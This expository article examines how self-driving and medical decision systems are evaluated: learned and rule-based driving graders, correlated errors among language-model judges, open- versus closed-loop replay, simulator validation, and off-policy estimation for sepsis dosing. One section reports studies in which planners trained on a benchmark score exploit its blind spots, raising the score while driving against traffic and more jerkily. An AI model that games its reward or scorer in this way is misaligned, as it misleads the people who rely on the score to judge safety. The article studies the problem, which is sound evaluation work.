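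Using human labels to correct a scorer can give a less precise estimate than using the labels directly. Lee and colleagues found this with all seven language models they tested as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

### How driving graders compare with people

Two related studies, both involving NVIDIA researchers, compared automatic driving graders with human judgement. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 1,166 pairs of paths from NAVSIM scenes. Each pair contained the path a human had driven and an alternative, and a grader had to pick the one an expert preferred. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 1,083 short clips of human driving, 23.3% of which annotators had labelled unreasonable. It mainly measured how often a grader scored a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one.

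Guessing would score 50% on either measure. The results, in percent, were:

| Grader | Picks the expert's preferred path (Song and colleagues) | Ranks reasonable above unreasonable driving (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (EPDMS) | 41.4 | 57.7 |
| General OpenAI model | 55.2 (GPT-5) | 48.6 (GPT-5.4) |
| Model trained for the task | 76.0 (DriveCritic) | 78.9 (DriveJudge) |

The fixed rules performed very badly here, but both studies deliberately used scenes where such rules struggle, so 41.4% isn't the error rate of EPDMS in ordinary traffic. In 503 of Song and colleagues' pairs, the two paths differed only in progress, and the human had made less. EPDMS automatically scores the path with more progress higher, but the expert preferred the human's path in 304 of these pairs. This shows that a rule can be consistently wrong in situations that call for caution.

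The general models' results show that accuracy figures can mislead. GPT-5.4's verdicts matched the annotators' on up to 76.7% of Sun and colleagues' clips, depending on the pass mark. But a grader that approved every clip would also match them on 76.7%, and GPT-5.4's scores ranked the clips no better than chance. Gemini 3.1 ranked them slightly better, at 56.6%. Newer general models may well improve on this, but they would have to be tested in the same way.

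DriveJudge does better by combining a language model with fixed rules. The model uses the camera images and a map to select the rules that matter in the scene, so that a car doesn't lose marks for leaving its lane to get around an obstacle. Still, at the strictest pass mark tested, its verdict differed from the annotators' on 16% of the clips. These were hard clips, but even the 0.1% false-alarm rate assumed in the fleet example produced a hundred false alarms for every real one.

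The human labels in the comparison also have weaknesses. Song and colleagues had a single expert, the main author, label their whole test set, and they did not measure whether another expert would agree. DriveCritic itself changed its answer in 18% of pairs when they swapped the order of the two paths.

### When the system and the scorer make the same mistakes

A scorer's sensitivity on hazards in general can be misleading if the scorer tends to fail where the system fails. If both were trained on the same data, they may both handle a fallen power line badly because neither has seen one. The scorer's 90% sensitivity then applies to scenes that the system mostly handles well, and its sensitivity is lower for the decisions that most need checking.

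The clearest measurements of shared errors among scorers come from language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared three leading models from different companies as graders of general chatbot answers. Each agreed with the trusted labels in 91–93% of cases, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. By a standard approximation, the three graders together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

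Researchers disagree about how much choosing a different supplier helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, whereas Hossain and colleagues found roughly as many across companies as within one. Both found more shared errors among more accurate models. Using a different type of program may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized grading model.

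None of these studies concerns driving, but they are relevant to Waymo's Critic, which shares a foundation model with the driving software and the simulator. If that model represents a rare object badly, even the simulator may reproduce it wrongly when engineers test a fix.

Waymo has two safeguards besides the onboard check of planned paths and the safety review before each release. Its foundation model produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layout, which other software can check more easily than a neural network's internal numbers. The company also compares its crash record with that of human drivers and reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries.

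The crash record is the most independent of these, because a crash happens whether or not the Critic detected a problem. The onboard check may be less independent than it sounds, because Waymo says the foundation model also generates signals for validating paths. If the model misses an object, the check could miss it too.

Waymo could measure how independent the Critic's errors are from the driving software's. Engineers could, for example, collect 200 hazardous scenes from sources that don't rely on either program, such as police reports, staged tests and random human audits. They would run the driving software in each scene and separately have the Critic grade a deliberately bad path through it. If the driving software mishandled 20 scenes and the Critic approved the bad path in 20, about 2 scenes would involve both errors if the errors were independent. If 12 did, the error correlation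 would be 0.56, the same as for the three language models. The Critic would then catch 90% of bad paths overall, but only 40% in the scenes where the driving software fails.

Some overlap is inevitable because some scenes are hard for any program. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by adjusting for each item's difficulty, as measured by a group of weaker models. On their main dataset, the correlation among leading models hardly changed, so that kind of difficulty didn't explain the correlation.

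### Training on the score

Even a scorer built separately loses some of its independence once developers train the system to score well on it. Many driving planners now learn first by imitating human drivers and then from a reward for good driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly use PDMS or EPDMS directly as that reward. Developers then often publish the same score as evidence of improvement. Yang and colleagues warn that a composite score can rise because the planner exploits an easy component.

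*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares planners before and after such training. One version of the ReCogDrive planner improved its PDMS from 0.863 to 0.905, but it followed the direction of traffic less often, kept to its lane less well, and planned paths whose changes of heading were more than three times as jittery.

PDMS gave the planner no incentive to avoid any of this. It assigns no weight to the direction of traffic, which Zhu and colleagues confirmed with 42 pairs of otherwise closely matched paths. One path in each pair travelled almost 9 metres against traffic on average, but their scores differed by an average of 0.00002. Jitter goes unpenalised because the benchmark first simulates how a controller would steer the car along the path, which smooths out much of the wobble, and the comfort rule then passes anything below a fixed limit. Planners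 failed that rule in only 0.14% of cases.

A broader score helps only partly. ReCogDrive's EPDMS also rose after training, even though two of the score's components, traffic direction and lane keeping, got worse.

Zhu and colleagues then tested the planners in a simulator on 288 difficult scenes. In each scene, the planner drove for four seconds and made a new plan every half second. They ran the test once with a simulated controller and once with direct playback, which moves the car exactly as planned. The table shows how much optimizing for the score changed each planner's PDMS. The first four planners learned from a reward, while TOAD searches for high-scoring paths as it drives.

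| Planner | With controller | With direct playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five, the gain turned into a loss. With direct playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 scenes before the training and in 111 after it. Its improvement therefore depended on the controller, which differs from car to car. The trained planner wouldn't necessarily do worse on a road, because real cars have controllers.

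NoRD shows that training on a score can work. Its score and nearly all the separate measures of its driving improved together, perhaps because it started from a much lower level and had more ordinary faults to fix.

Training on the score also changes the scorer's error rates. Suppose developers use the scorer from the fleet example as the reward, and training removes all 9 hazards that it can detect. The system is now safer, with 1 hazard in a million decisions instead of 10. But the scorer can't detect the one that remains, so its sensitivity to this system's hazards has fallen from 90% to zero. If the training also introduced 20 new hazards that the scorer can't detect, the scorer would still raise no true alarms. To tell these cases apart, the developers need a new audit of the retrained version and at least one measure of safety that they kept out of the training.

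## Replaying logs and simulating what follows

Developers who retrain a car's software want to know how it will drive before they put it on the road. The cheapest test is to run the new version on recordings of the old version's drives. This test is open-loop, meaning that the new version's decisions don't affect what happens next in the recording.

### A new version on an old recording

Suppose version 5.2 approached a stopped van at 15 m/s and then braked at 4 m/s². Engineers feed the recording to version 5.3, which makes the same decisions as version 5.2 until half a second before the recorded braking starts, when it decides to brake just as hard. The test is exact up to and including that decision, because version 5.3 would have brought the car to the same place at the same speed.

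A tenth of a second later, the recording shows the car still travelling at 15 m/s. Under version 5.3 it would have slowed to 14.6 m/s. The positions differ by only two centimetres, so the recorded inputs are still a good approximation. By the time the recorded car starts to brake, the car under version 5.3 would have been half a metre further back and 2 m/s slower. A second and a half later, the positions differ by 3.5 metres.

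Version 5.3 keeps receiving inputs from a car that hasn't braked. It may output "brake" for five log entries in a row, although on the road it might have braked briefly, gained some room and eased off. A scorer that treats these outputs as five decisions counts one disagreement five times.

Small errors also compound when a planner's actions affect the situations it faces next. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) shows a learned planner that chose the same lane as the human driver. After half a second of simulated driving it was extrapolating its own errors, and it eventually left the road. Wang and colleagues describe a slower version, in which a planner drives slightly too slowly, misses a green light, waits through the red and runs out of time. A four-second test would deduct only about 2% for the slowness.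 Wang and colleagues offer this as a plausible mechanism and did not measure how often it happens.

Recorded road users also do not react to what the new version does. If it cuts in front of another car, that car continues along its recorded path, so the manoeuvre may look safe even though on the road the other driver might have braked hard or swerved. In the van example, the driver behind would have seen brake lights half a second earlier, but in the recording that driver still follows at the old speed.

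Finally, the new version gets into situations that the old one never reached. If version 5.3 pulls out to pass the van where version 5.2 waited, it will meet oncoming traffic from a position where the log has no camera images. Logs from other days may not contain anything similar either, because version 5.2 always waited.

### Open-loop scores against closed-loop driving

Researchers have tried to measure how much these gaps matter by giving the same planners both kinds of test. Dauner and colleagues used nuPlan, a simulator that draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planner's predicted path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives for 15 seconds and the simulator checks for collisions, progress and comfort, among other things. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

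| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others replay | Closed-loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a simple car-following rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| IDM with gentler acceleration | 48 | 66 | 54 |
| PDM-Open, learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner that worked alone, although its only inputs were the car's own motion and the centreline of its route, with no information about other road users. PDM-Closed drove far better, but its open-loop score was less than half as high. Part of its driving advantage came from choosing between candidate paths with a function that closely resembles the closed-loop score.

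The last row gives a reason for caution about the closed-loop test. The human's path loses 14 points when the other cars react, because the human was responding to real drivers and the simulated ones behave differently. The simulated drivers also follow the IDM rule, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced nuPlan, acknowledges that this may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage.

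Evaluations on the nuScenes dataset also measured distance from the human's path, and a program without sensors matched complete driving systems. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) first reported this result in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, then examined how the complete systems used their cameras. When they fed blank images to one system, VAD, its perception failed completely but its plans hardly got worse. Changing the speed it received altered its plans drastically.

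Li and colleagues' own sensorless program came within 0.35 metres of the human's path on average, against 0.46 for UniAD, a well-known system that uses cameras. A developer who compared only these distances would have picked the sensorless program, although its plans hit the edge of the road in 2.9% of cases, against 1.6% for UniAD.

Newer open-loop scores do better. Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners tested both in open loop and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the planners in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and around 0 if the two are unrelated. If distance from the human path predicted the closed-loop ranking perfectly, the correlation would be −1, since a smaller distance is better. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven planners. The ranks in their table give about −0.14,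 but with so few planners either figure could easily be due to chance.

PDMS, the rule-based score that penalizes collisions and leaving the road, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The two tests put 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order. Progress on its own had a correlation of 0.83, staying on the drivable area 0.71, time to collision 0.59 and the collision term 0.45.

Bench2Drive takes off marks for unfinished routes and other faults as well as collisions, so a planner can do badly without hitting anything. The correlation of 0.45 therefore doesn't show that collisions in an open-loop test are a poor predictor of collisions in traffic. Measuring how well the collision term predicts collisions would require comparing it with collision counts from the closed-loop test. The eight planners' scores on this term also range only from 97.8 to 99.5, and leaving out SafeDrive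 raises the correlation to about 0.67.

SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight planners and came third on PDMS, but only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to its caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation has two problems. The scores they compare come from the version of Bench2Drive's rules that leaves speed out of the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two planners that moved ahead of it in the closed-loop ranking. Something else probably contributed, but it can't be identified from the published totals.

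The 0.90 correlation is encouraging but uncertain. With only eight planners, a standard approximation gives a plausible range of about 0.5 to 0.98 for the true value. Most of the closed-loop results also come from a single run, and the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs. Neither test puts a car on a real road. NAVSIM moves a simulated car among recorded road users, and Bench2Drive runs entirely in CARLA, a simulator with hand-built scenes.

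### Pseudo-simulation

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method intended to reproduce part of a closed-loop evaluation without running the loop.

In the first stage, the planner receives a real recorded scene and plans four seconds ahead. A simulator moves the car along that plan among other vehicles that react to it, and the scorer grades the result. The second stage tests what the planner would do next if it ended up slightly away from where the human driver did. Before testing any planner, the researchers reconstruct each scene in three dimensions and render what the cameras would have seen from nearby positions. These positions are spaced every half metre up to two metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds, and every five metres along the road. The planner plans again from each position,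 and the scorer grades those plans too.

Positions close to the end of the planner's own first plan count most. Each gets a weight of

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is its distance from that endpoint and σ² is set to 0.1. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. The final score is the first-stage score times the weighted average of the second-stage scores. Suppose the first plan scores 0.9, and only two positions have any real weight. One has a weight of 0.7 and a score of 1, the other a weight of 0.3 and a score of 0.5. The second stage averages 0.85, and the final score is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77.

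Pseudo-simulation takes about 13 runs of the planner per scene, compared with 80 for eight seconds of closed-loop simulation. Cao and colleagues compared its scores with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. The Pearson correlation was 0.89, so pseudo-simulation accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores. A single stage had a correlation of 0.83 and accounted for about 70%. Distance from the human path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores. Most of the improvement over older open-loop tests therefore comes from the scoring rules, and the second stage adds a modest amount.

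The comparison is with another simulator, and Cao and colleagues say they don't claim a correlation with driving on real roads. Both tests move the other vehicles with the IDM rule, so they may agree partly because they share its faults. The planners received exact positions of other road users, so the 0.89 result doesn't cover the rendered images. A separate experiment tested those images with a camera-based planner, which scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on synthetic copies of the same views. This suggests that the rendering does little harm. The planner scored 44.2 from the displaced positions.

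That drop is the most useful result for anyone judging a new version. DrivoR, one of the strongest planners on NAVSIM, had a collision score of 99.1 out of 100 on the real scenes of the harder test set, but 92.3 when it started from the displaced positions, where the human driver had not been.

### When only the size of the model changes

The comparisons so far are mostly between very different planners. An update often changes a planner much less, and the evidence for open-loop scores is better for these smaller changes. In Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), researchers trained models of the same design with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. As they increased the computing power for training, the models' open-loop errors in predicting road users' movements fell along a smooth curve. The researchers then adapted the models to drive a car in 30-second simulations,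 in which some road users replayed their recorded movements and others reacted. The number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve.

A scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The failure rate therefore partly measures how well the model imitates people, as does the open-loop error, so some of the agreement between the two comes from how they are defined. The published curve doesn't separate collisions from the other failures.

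Wang and colleagues credit Waymo with showing that the relationship does not hold across different designs, but Waymo tested only one. Its researchers note that earlier studies comparing different models had found poor agreement, and suggest that differences in design, size and training objective obscured the relationship. That explanation is reasonable, but nobody has yet run a controlled comparison to test it.

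Two smaller studies are consistent with Waymo's. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), models of one design collided and left the road less often in closed-loop tests as their training data increased, though the improvement levelled off at around 20,000 scenes for those that learned by imitation. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) found, within one model, that errors in the resulting path correlated better with closed-loop success than errors in single steering or acceleration commands did.

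An open-loop score is still not safe to use for every small update. Dauner and colleagues changed only the IDM planner's acceleration setting, and its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 while its closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 77 to 54. When they gave a stripped-down PDM-Open two seconds of the car's past motion, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72 and its closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38. Waymo's result covers updates that make the same model bigger and train it longer, but many updates make other kinds of changes.

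### Simulating the rest of the scene

The log doesn't show what would have happened after version 5.3's first different decision, so engineers have to simulate it. They replay a few seconds of the log to give the software a history to work from, then hand over control. The software receives simulated sensor data and returns steering and acceleration commands. The simulator moves the car and other road users, generates the next sensor data and repeats the cycle.

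One way to generate camera images is to reconstruct the recorded scene in three dimensions and render it from the car's new position, as pseudo-simulation does. This works near the original route, but Waymo points out that the images break down when the car strays too far, because no camera recorded what it would now see. The Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, instead generates the missing views and matching laser-scanner data. Engineers can use it to test, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. But whatever the model generates behind a parked van is a guess, so it could show a plausible street and leave out a child who was really there.

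The other road users are at least as difficult. The IDM rule that nuPlan uses gives each simulated car an acceleration of

a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap the driver considers safe. The engineers choose the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ. On a clear road, the car accelerates towards v₀. If the gap shrinks to half of s*, the last term becomes 4, and with a at 1 m/s² the car brakes at more than 3 m/s². A simulated car behind our early-braking version 5.3 would therefore always brake too. Real drivers are sometimes looking at their phones, so a simulator with such traffic will tend to understate the danger of braking unexpectedly.

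Some researchers prefer not to simulate how other road users react. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA from detailed maps and satellite images, and takes its traffic from roadside camera footage. The tested car drives freely, but all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The researchers judged existing models of reactive traffic too immature, partly because these can become unstable at crowded intersections and partly because there is no robust test of whether the reactions are realistic. A benchmark described as closed-loop can therefore still have road users who drive into the tested car when it isn't where it was in the recording.

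### Checking a simulator against the road

The simplest check is to compare totals, such as how often the car brakes hard in simulation and on the road. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) explains that this isn't enough, because the totals can match even when the car brakes for different reasons. For example, the simulated car might brake in crowded scenes for pedestrians who aren't there, while the real one brakes on a highway for scraps of tyre.

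Urtasun runs Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, and she argues for paired tests. Waabi records a real drive, recreates the scene in its simulator and lets the same software release drive through it. It then compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, a syndicated article, Urtasun explains the score using the example of a truck travelling at 30 m/s. As the truck advances 30 metres, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. Waabi restarts the comparison about every 20 seconds because no simulator can match a real scene for long.

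In 20 seconds such a truck covers 600 metres. If the relative error stays the same, the simulated truck ends up about two metres from the real one. That is harmless on an empty highway, but behind a queue it could be the difference between a near miss and a crash. The average is also a poor measure of the worst cases. A simulator that matched 99 snippets out of 100 to 99.9% and the last to only 80% would also score 99.7%, and that last snippet might be the one with the emergency stop. In the same article Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival company Wayve, called the match a strong result but said that its significance was unclear without technical details. Urtasun calls it "irrefutable evidence", which is much too strong a claim for a number without a published breakdown.

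Paired tests have another limit that better reporting wouldn't remove. They show only that the simulator reproduces the behavior of the software release that drove the truck, in the scenes that release encountered. Anyone who uses the simulator to judge the next release has to assume that it is just as accurate in the scenes the new software encounters.

A more direct check for updates is whether the simulator ranks several software versions in the same order as real driving does. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports such a test for six versions of the carmaker's driving software. The rankings matched, and the correlation between simulated and real results was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because one measure counts good performance and the other bad. With only six versions, however, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible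 with a true value of only 0.1, by the same approximation as before.

Engineers can also use pairs to correct the simulator's results. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that measures the simulator's bias in a small number of paired trials, then uses it to correct the results of a large number of simulated ones. The arithmetic is the same as for correcting a scorer with human labels. Suppose a car strays 20 centimetres from the lane centre on average in 10,000 simulated events. In 200 of those events that also happened on the road, the real car strayed 3 centimetres further on average than the simulated one. The corrected estimate is 23 centimetres. *Sim2Val* (2025) tested a related method on real driving, replaying two seconds of each recorded event and simulating the next eight. It found that simulated and real measurements were highly correlated. For a new version, though,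 the 200 real events have to come from that version, so it has to drive on the road before engineers can correct its estimate.

Engineers who have no real drives to compare against can still run the same driving software in two simulators. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares a simulator that generates its images with one that reconstructs them. Both use the same traffic, physics and starting point, so any difference in driving comes from the images. A large difference shows that at least one simulator is wrong, but a small difference is weaker evidence that they are accurate, since both could be wrong in the same way.

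Critics think developers rely too heavily on simulation. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* that only testing can show whether a world model is good enough, and that companies don't do enough of it. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo replied with its crash record and said internal benchmarks show its simulator is the most realistic yet, but gave no figure. The crash record is good evidence about the cars that produced it, but not about whether the simulator would have caught a fault in the next release.

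### What replay does establish

Plain replay can answer some questions without a simulated world, such as whether a new version still gets old cases right. Urtasun grants that even simulators with little realism can catch bugs and regressions, which are faults that an update introduces into something that used to work. In entry 422 of the braking log, the monitor let the car continue, and the recording shows that this was wrong. If the monitor in version 5.3 intervenes when given the same inputs, it has corrected that error. It has a new error if it now lets the car continue in entry 419, where intervening was right. A developer can rerun thousands of such cases after every change.

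Replay is especially good for testing perception, because what a program detects in an image doesn't change the image. For example, we assumed earlier that the car detects every stationary obstacle at 30 metres. If version 5.2 detected a parked trailer at 40 metres and version 5.3 only detects it at 25 on the same recording, then version 5.3 violates the assumption, regardless of how the scene would have continued.

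Developers can also use replay to pick out the decisions that people should review. Suppose the two versions give different answers in 300 scenes across the 50,000 logged decisions. At one minute per decision, a reviewer could check the first difference in each scene in five hours, while checking the whole log would take more than 800. Developers can make the same comparison on live inputs by running the new version in shadow mode, where its decisions take no effect.

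The number of disagreements doesn't measure safety, since version 5.3 could be right in all 300 cases or in none. As with a scorer's flags, reviewers also need a random sample of the cases where the versions agree, because both may be making the same mistake. Where the versions disagree, reviewers can judge whether version 5.3's decision was reasonable given the information it had, but they can't tell from the recording how it would have turned out.

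## Estimating the outcome of decisions not taken

Engineers can simulate a car braking behind a van, but nobody has a comparable simulator for a patient in intensive care. If a new version of a dosing program would have given a patient more of a drug than the old version did, the log doesn't show what the higher dose would have done. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate this from other patients' records. It uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform.

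The usual example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and keep adjusting both. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) divides each patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, a rule picks one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, for 25 options in all. The outcome is whether the patient is alive 90 days after admission.

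Off-policy evaluation normally estimates an average outcome. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) distinguishes whether new patients will do better under a new rule from whether a particular past patient would have survived under it. Answering the second question requires further assumptions about that patient. Marking a single past dose as a fatal mistake implies that the patient would have survived with a different dose, and a good estimate of the average doesn't justify that claim.

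### Reweighting the log

The basic method is importance sampling. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new rule would have been likely to choose, and less to the others. For a patient with T decisions, the weight is a product of ratios:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

estimate = (1/N) × sum of (w × R) over all N patients

Here s is the patient's recorded condition (the state), a is the treatment given, and π(a|s) is the probability that a rule chooses that treatment in that state. R is the outcome, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death.

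Suppose the old rule gives a high dose to 20% of patients in a given clinical state and the new rule would give it to 90%. The estimate for the new rule weights each high-dose patient by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and each low-dose patient by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If 85% of patients survived on the high dose and 75% on the low one, overall survival was 77% under the old rule and is estimated at 84% under the new one.

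Importance sampling gives the right answer on average if its assumptions hold, but a single estimate can be far off and can even exceed 100% survival. The weighted form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

weighted estimate = sum of (w × R) / sum of w

This estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes and varies less. It has some bias in small logs, but the bias shrinks as the log grows. Its drawback is that it looks plausible even when one patient has nearly all the weight.

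### What the estimate assumes

Both forms require overlap, meaning that the old rule must sometimes have made each decision the new rule would make in a similar situation. Without overlap, a learning program can prefer a treatment just because nobody has seen it fail. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the program rated the untried option above treatments with known poor results.

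The log also has to contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Otherwise there is confounding, and the treatment gets credit or blame it did not earn. These invented figures show deaths among 200 patients:

| Patients | Died with treatment | Died without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

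Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, but the bottom row makes it look harmful because doctors mostly treated the severe cases. If the log records severity, reweighting gives the correct death rates, 22.5% if everyone is treated and 30% if nobody is. If doctors judged severity by eye and didn't record it, only the bottom row is available. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the log contains every factor that, like severity, affects both treatment and survival. Someone who knows the disease has to argue that it does.

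Finally, the recorded state must keep whatever matters from the patient's history, such as the last dose of a drug or the total dose so far. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements and learned a treatment rule from the groups. When they repeated the sorting with different random starting points, the new rules agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. The learned rule was therefore unstable. This doesn't show that any particular estimate of its value was wrong, but an evaluator who uses the same groups as the state relies on the same arbitrary sorting.

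### Ten decisions in a row

Because the weights multiply, they become extreme when a patient's treatment involves many decisions. In the dosing example, one high dose has a weight of 4.5, so ten in a row have a weight of 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million. Among patients whose state stayed the same, the new rule would give ten high doses in a row to 35%, while the old rule would give them to one in ten million. A log of 100,000 patients probably contains no such case, and if it does, that one patient's survival or death determines the estimate.

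Effective sample size measures how many equally weighted records would carry about as much information as the weighted log:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / sum of w²

If 999 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 4. In the ten-dose example, each unit of effective sample size requires about 1.2 million patients on average, so an effective sample size of 100 would require about 120 million.

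Much the same happens with real data. Gottesman and colleagues used records of 19,275 sepsis patients, learned a rule from 80% of them and evaluated it on the other 3,855. Their rule always picked a single treatment, so a patient had a weight above zero only if the doctors had made the recommended choice at every step. On average, only 25 patients met this condition. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, against 13 for all patients, so they weren't typical. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. These figures count every patient with a weight above zero, so the effective sample size from the formula above can't be larger.

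The researchers repeated the evaluation with 50 random splits of the data. The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. In one of the weighted versions, never treating anyone appeared to be the best rule. The only patients who matched that rule were the ones doctors had left untreated, mostly because they were less ill.

### Predicting outcomes instead

An evaluator can avoid the long products of weights by predicting outcomes with a model. Fitted Q-evaluation learns a function Q(s, a), the expected outcome if a patient in state s gets treatment a now and the new rule decides everything afterwards. For each logged step, the evaluator calculates a target:

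target = r + γ × sum over a′ of π_new(a′|s′) × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is any reward at this step, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. At the last step, the target is r. The evaluator fits Q to these targets, recalculates them with the new Q, and repeats until the values settle. Each round carries information about survival one step further back. To estimate the value of the new rule, the evaluator sums π_new(a|s) × Q(s, a) over the possible actions in each patient's first state, then averages the sums across patients.

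Fitted Q-evaluation still requires a log that contains all confounders and an adequate state, and a model flexible enough to represent the true values. Where the log has few examples of a treatment, the model extrapolates, and this can't be detected from the result. With Gottesman and colleagues' simpler patient model, the estimated value of their learned rule was about 70, although a value of 50 would mean that nobody died and the doctors' actual results came to about 30.

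The doubly robust method uses the logged outcomes to correct the model's predictions, much as human labels can correct a scorer. It works backwards from the end of each patient's record:

V_t = sum over a of π_new(a|s_t) × Q(s_t, a) + w_t × (r_t + γ × V_(t+1) − Q(s_t, a_t))

The first part is the model's prediction, and the second is the model's error on what happened, weighted by the ratio w_t for that one step. The estimate is the average of V₁ over all patients. If the model in the one-step example predicted 90% survival on the high dose instead of the correct 85%, its estimate for the new rule would be 88.5%. The correction averages 0.2 × 4.5 × (−5), or −4.5 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 84%.

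Given overlap and no hidden confounders, doubly robust estimation gives the right answer in a large log if either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities are correct. In practice, both may be wrong. In the sepsis data, a weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned rule over the doctors. That advantage may have arisen because the model overestimated the rule's results, since it disappeared when the estimate used weights alone.

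### When the old version never varied

Doctors differ in how they treat similar patients, which provides some overlap, but software often makes the same decision every time it encounters the same state. If version 5.2 of a dosing program always gives 10 units in a certain state and version 5.3 would give 12, no patient in the log got 12 units in that state. *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2020) notes that importance sampling and doubly robust methods need the probability of each treatment to stay away from 0 and 1. That rules them out even for some planned experiments, such as those that switch between two treatments at set times.

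Suppose the two versions agree on every decision for 9,400 of 10,000 patients. These patients get a weight of 1 and the other 600 get 0. If 97% of the 9,400 survived, the weighted estimate for version 5.3 is 97%. The effective sample size is high, at 9,400, but the log contains no data on version 5.3's treatment of the other 600. The average weight of 0.94 is one warning sign, because it should be close to 1. The log can only establish that the survival rate for all 10,000 patients under version 5.3 would have been between 91.2%, if none of the 600 survived, and 97.2%, if all of them did.

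If the program decided alone and the log holds all its inputs, no hidden factor can have influenced its choice. Software logs can therefore be free of the confounding that doctors' records tend to have, but they lack the overlap found in those records. When doctors override the program, the log gains some variety, but they probably override it for reasons that aren't in the log.

Developers can create overlap by letting the program choose at random between doses that doctors consider equally acceptable, and logging the probability of each choice. If the program picks the less usual dose 5% of the time, patients who got that dose have a weight of 20 in the estimate for a new version that always picks it. A patient who got it twice has a weight of 400, so this method works best when there are only a few decisions per patient. It also doesn't justify trying a dose that doctors consider unsafe.

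### Can the estimates tell good rules from bad?

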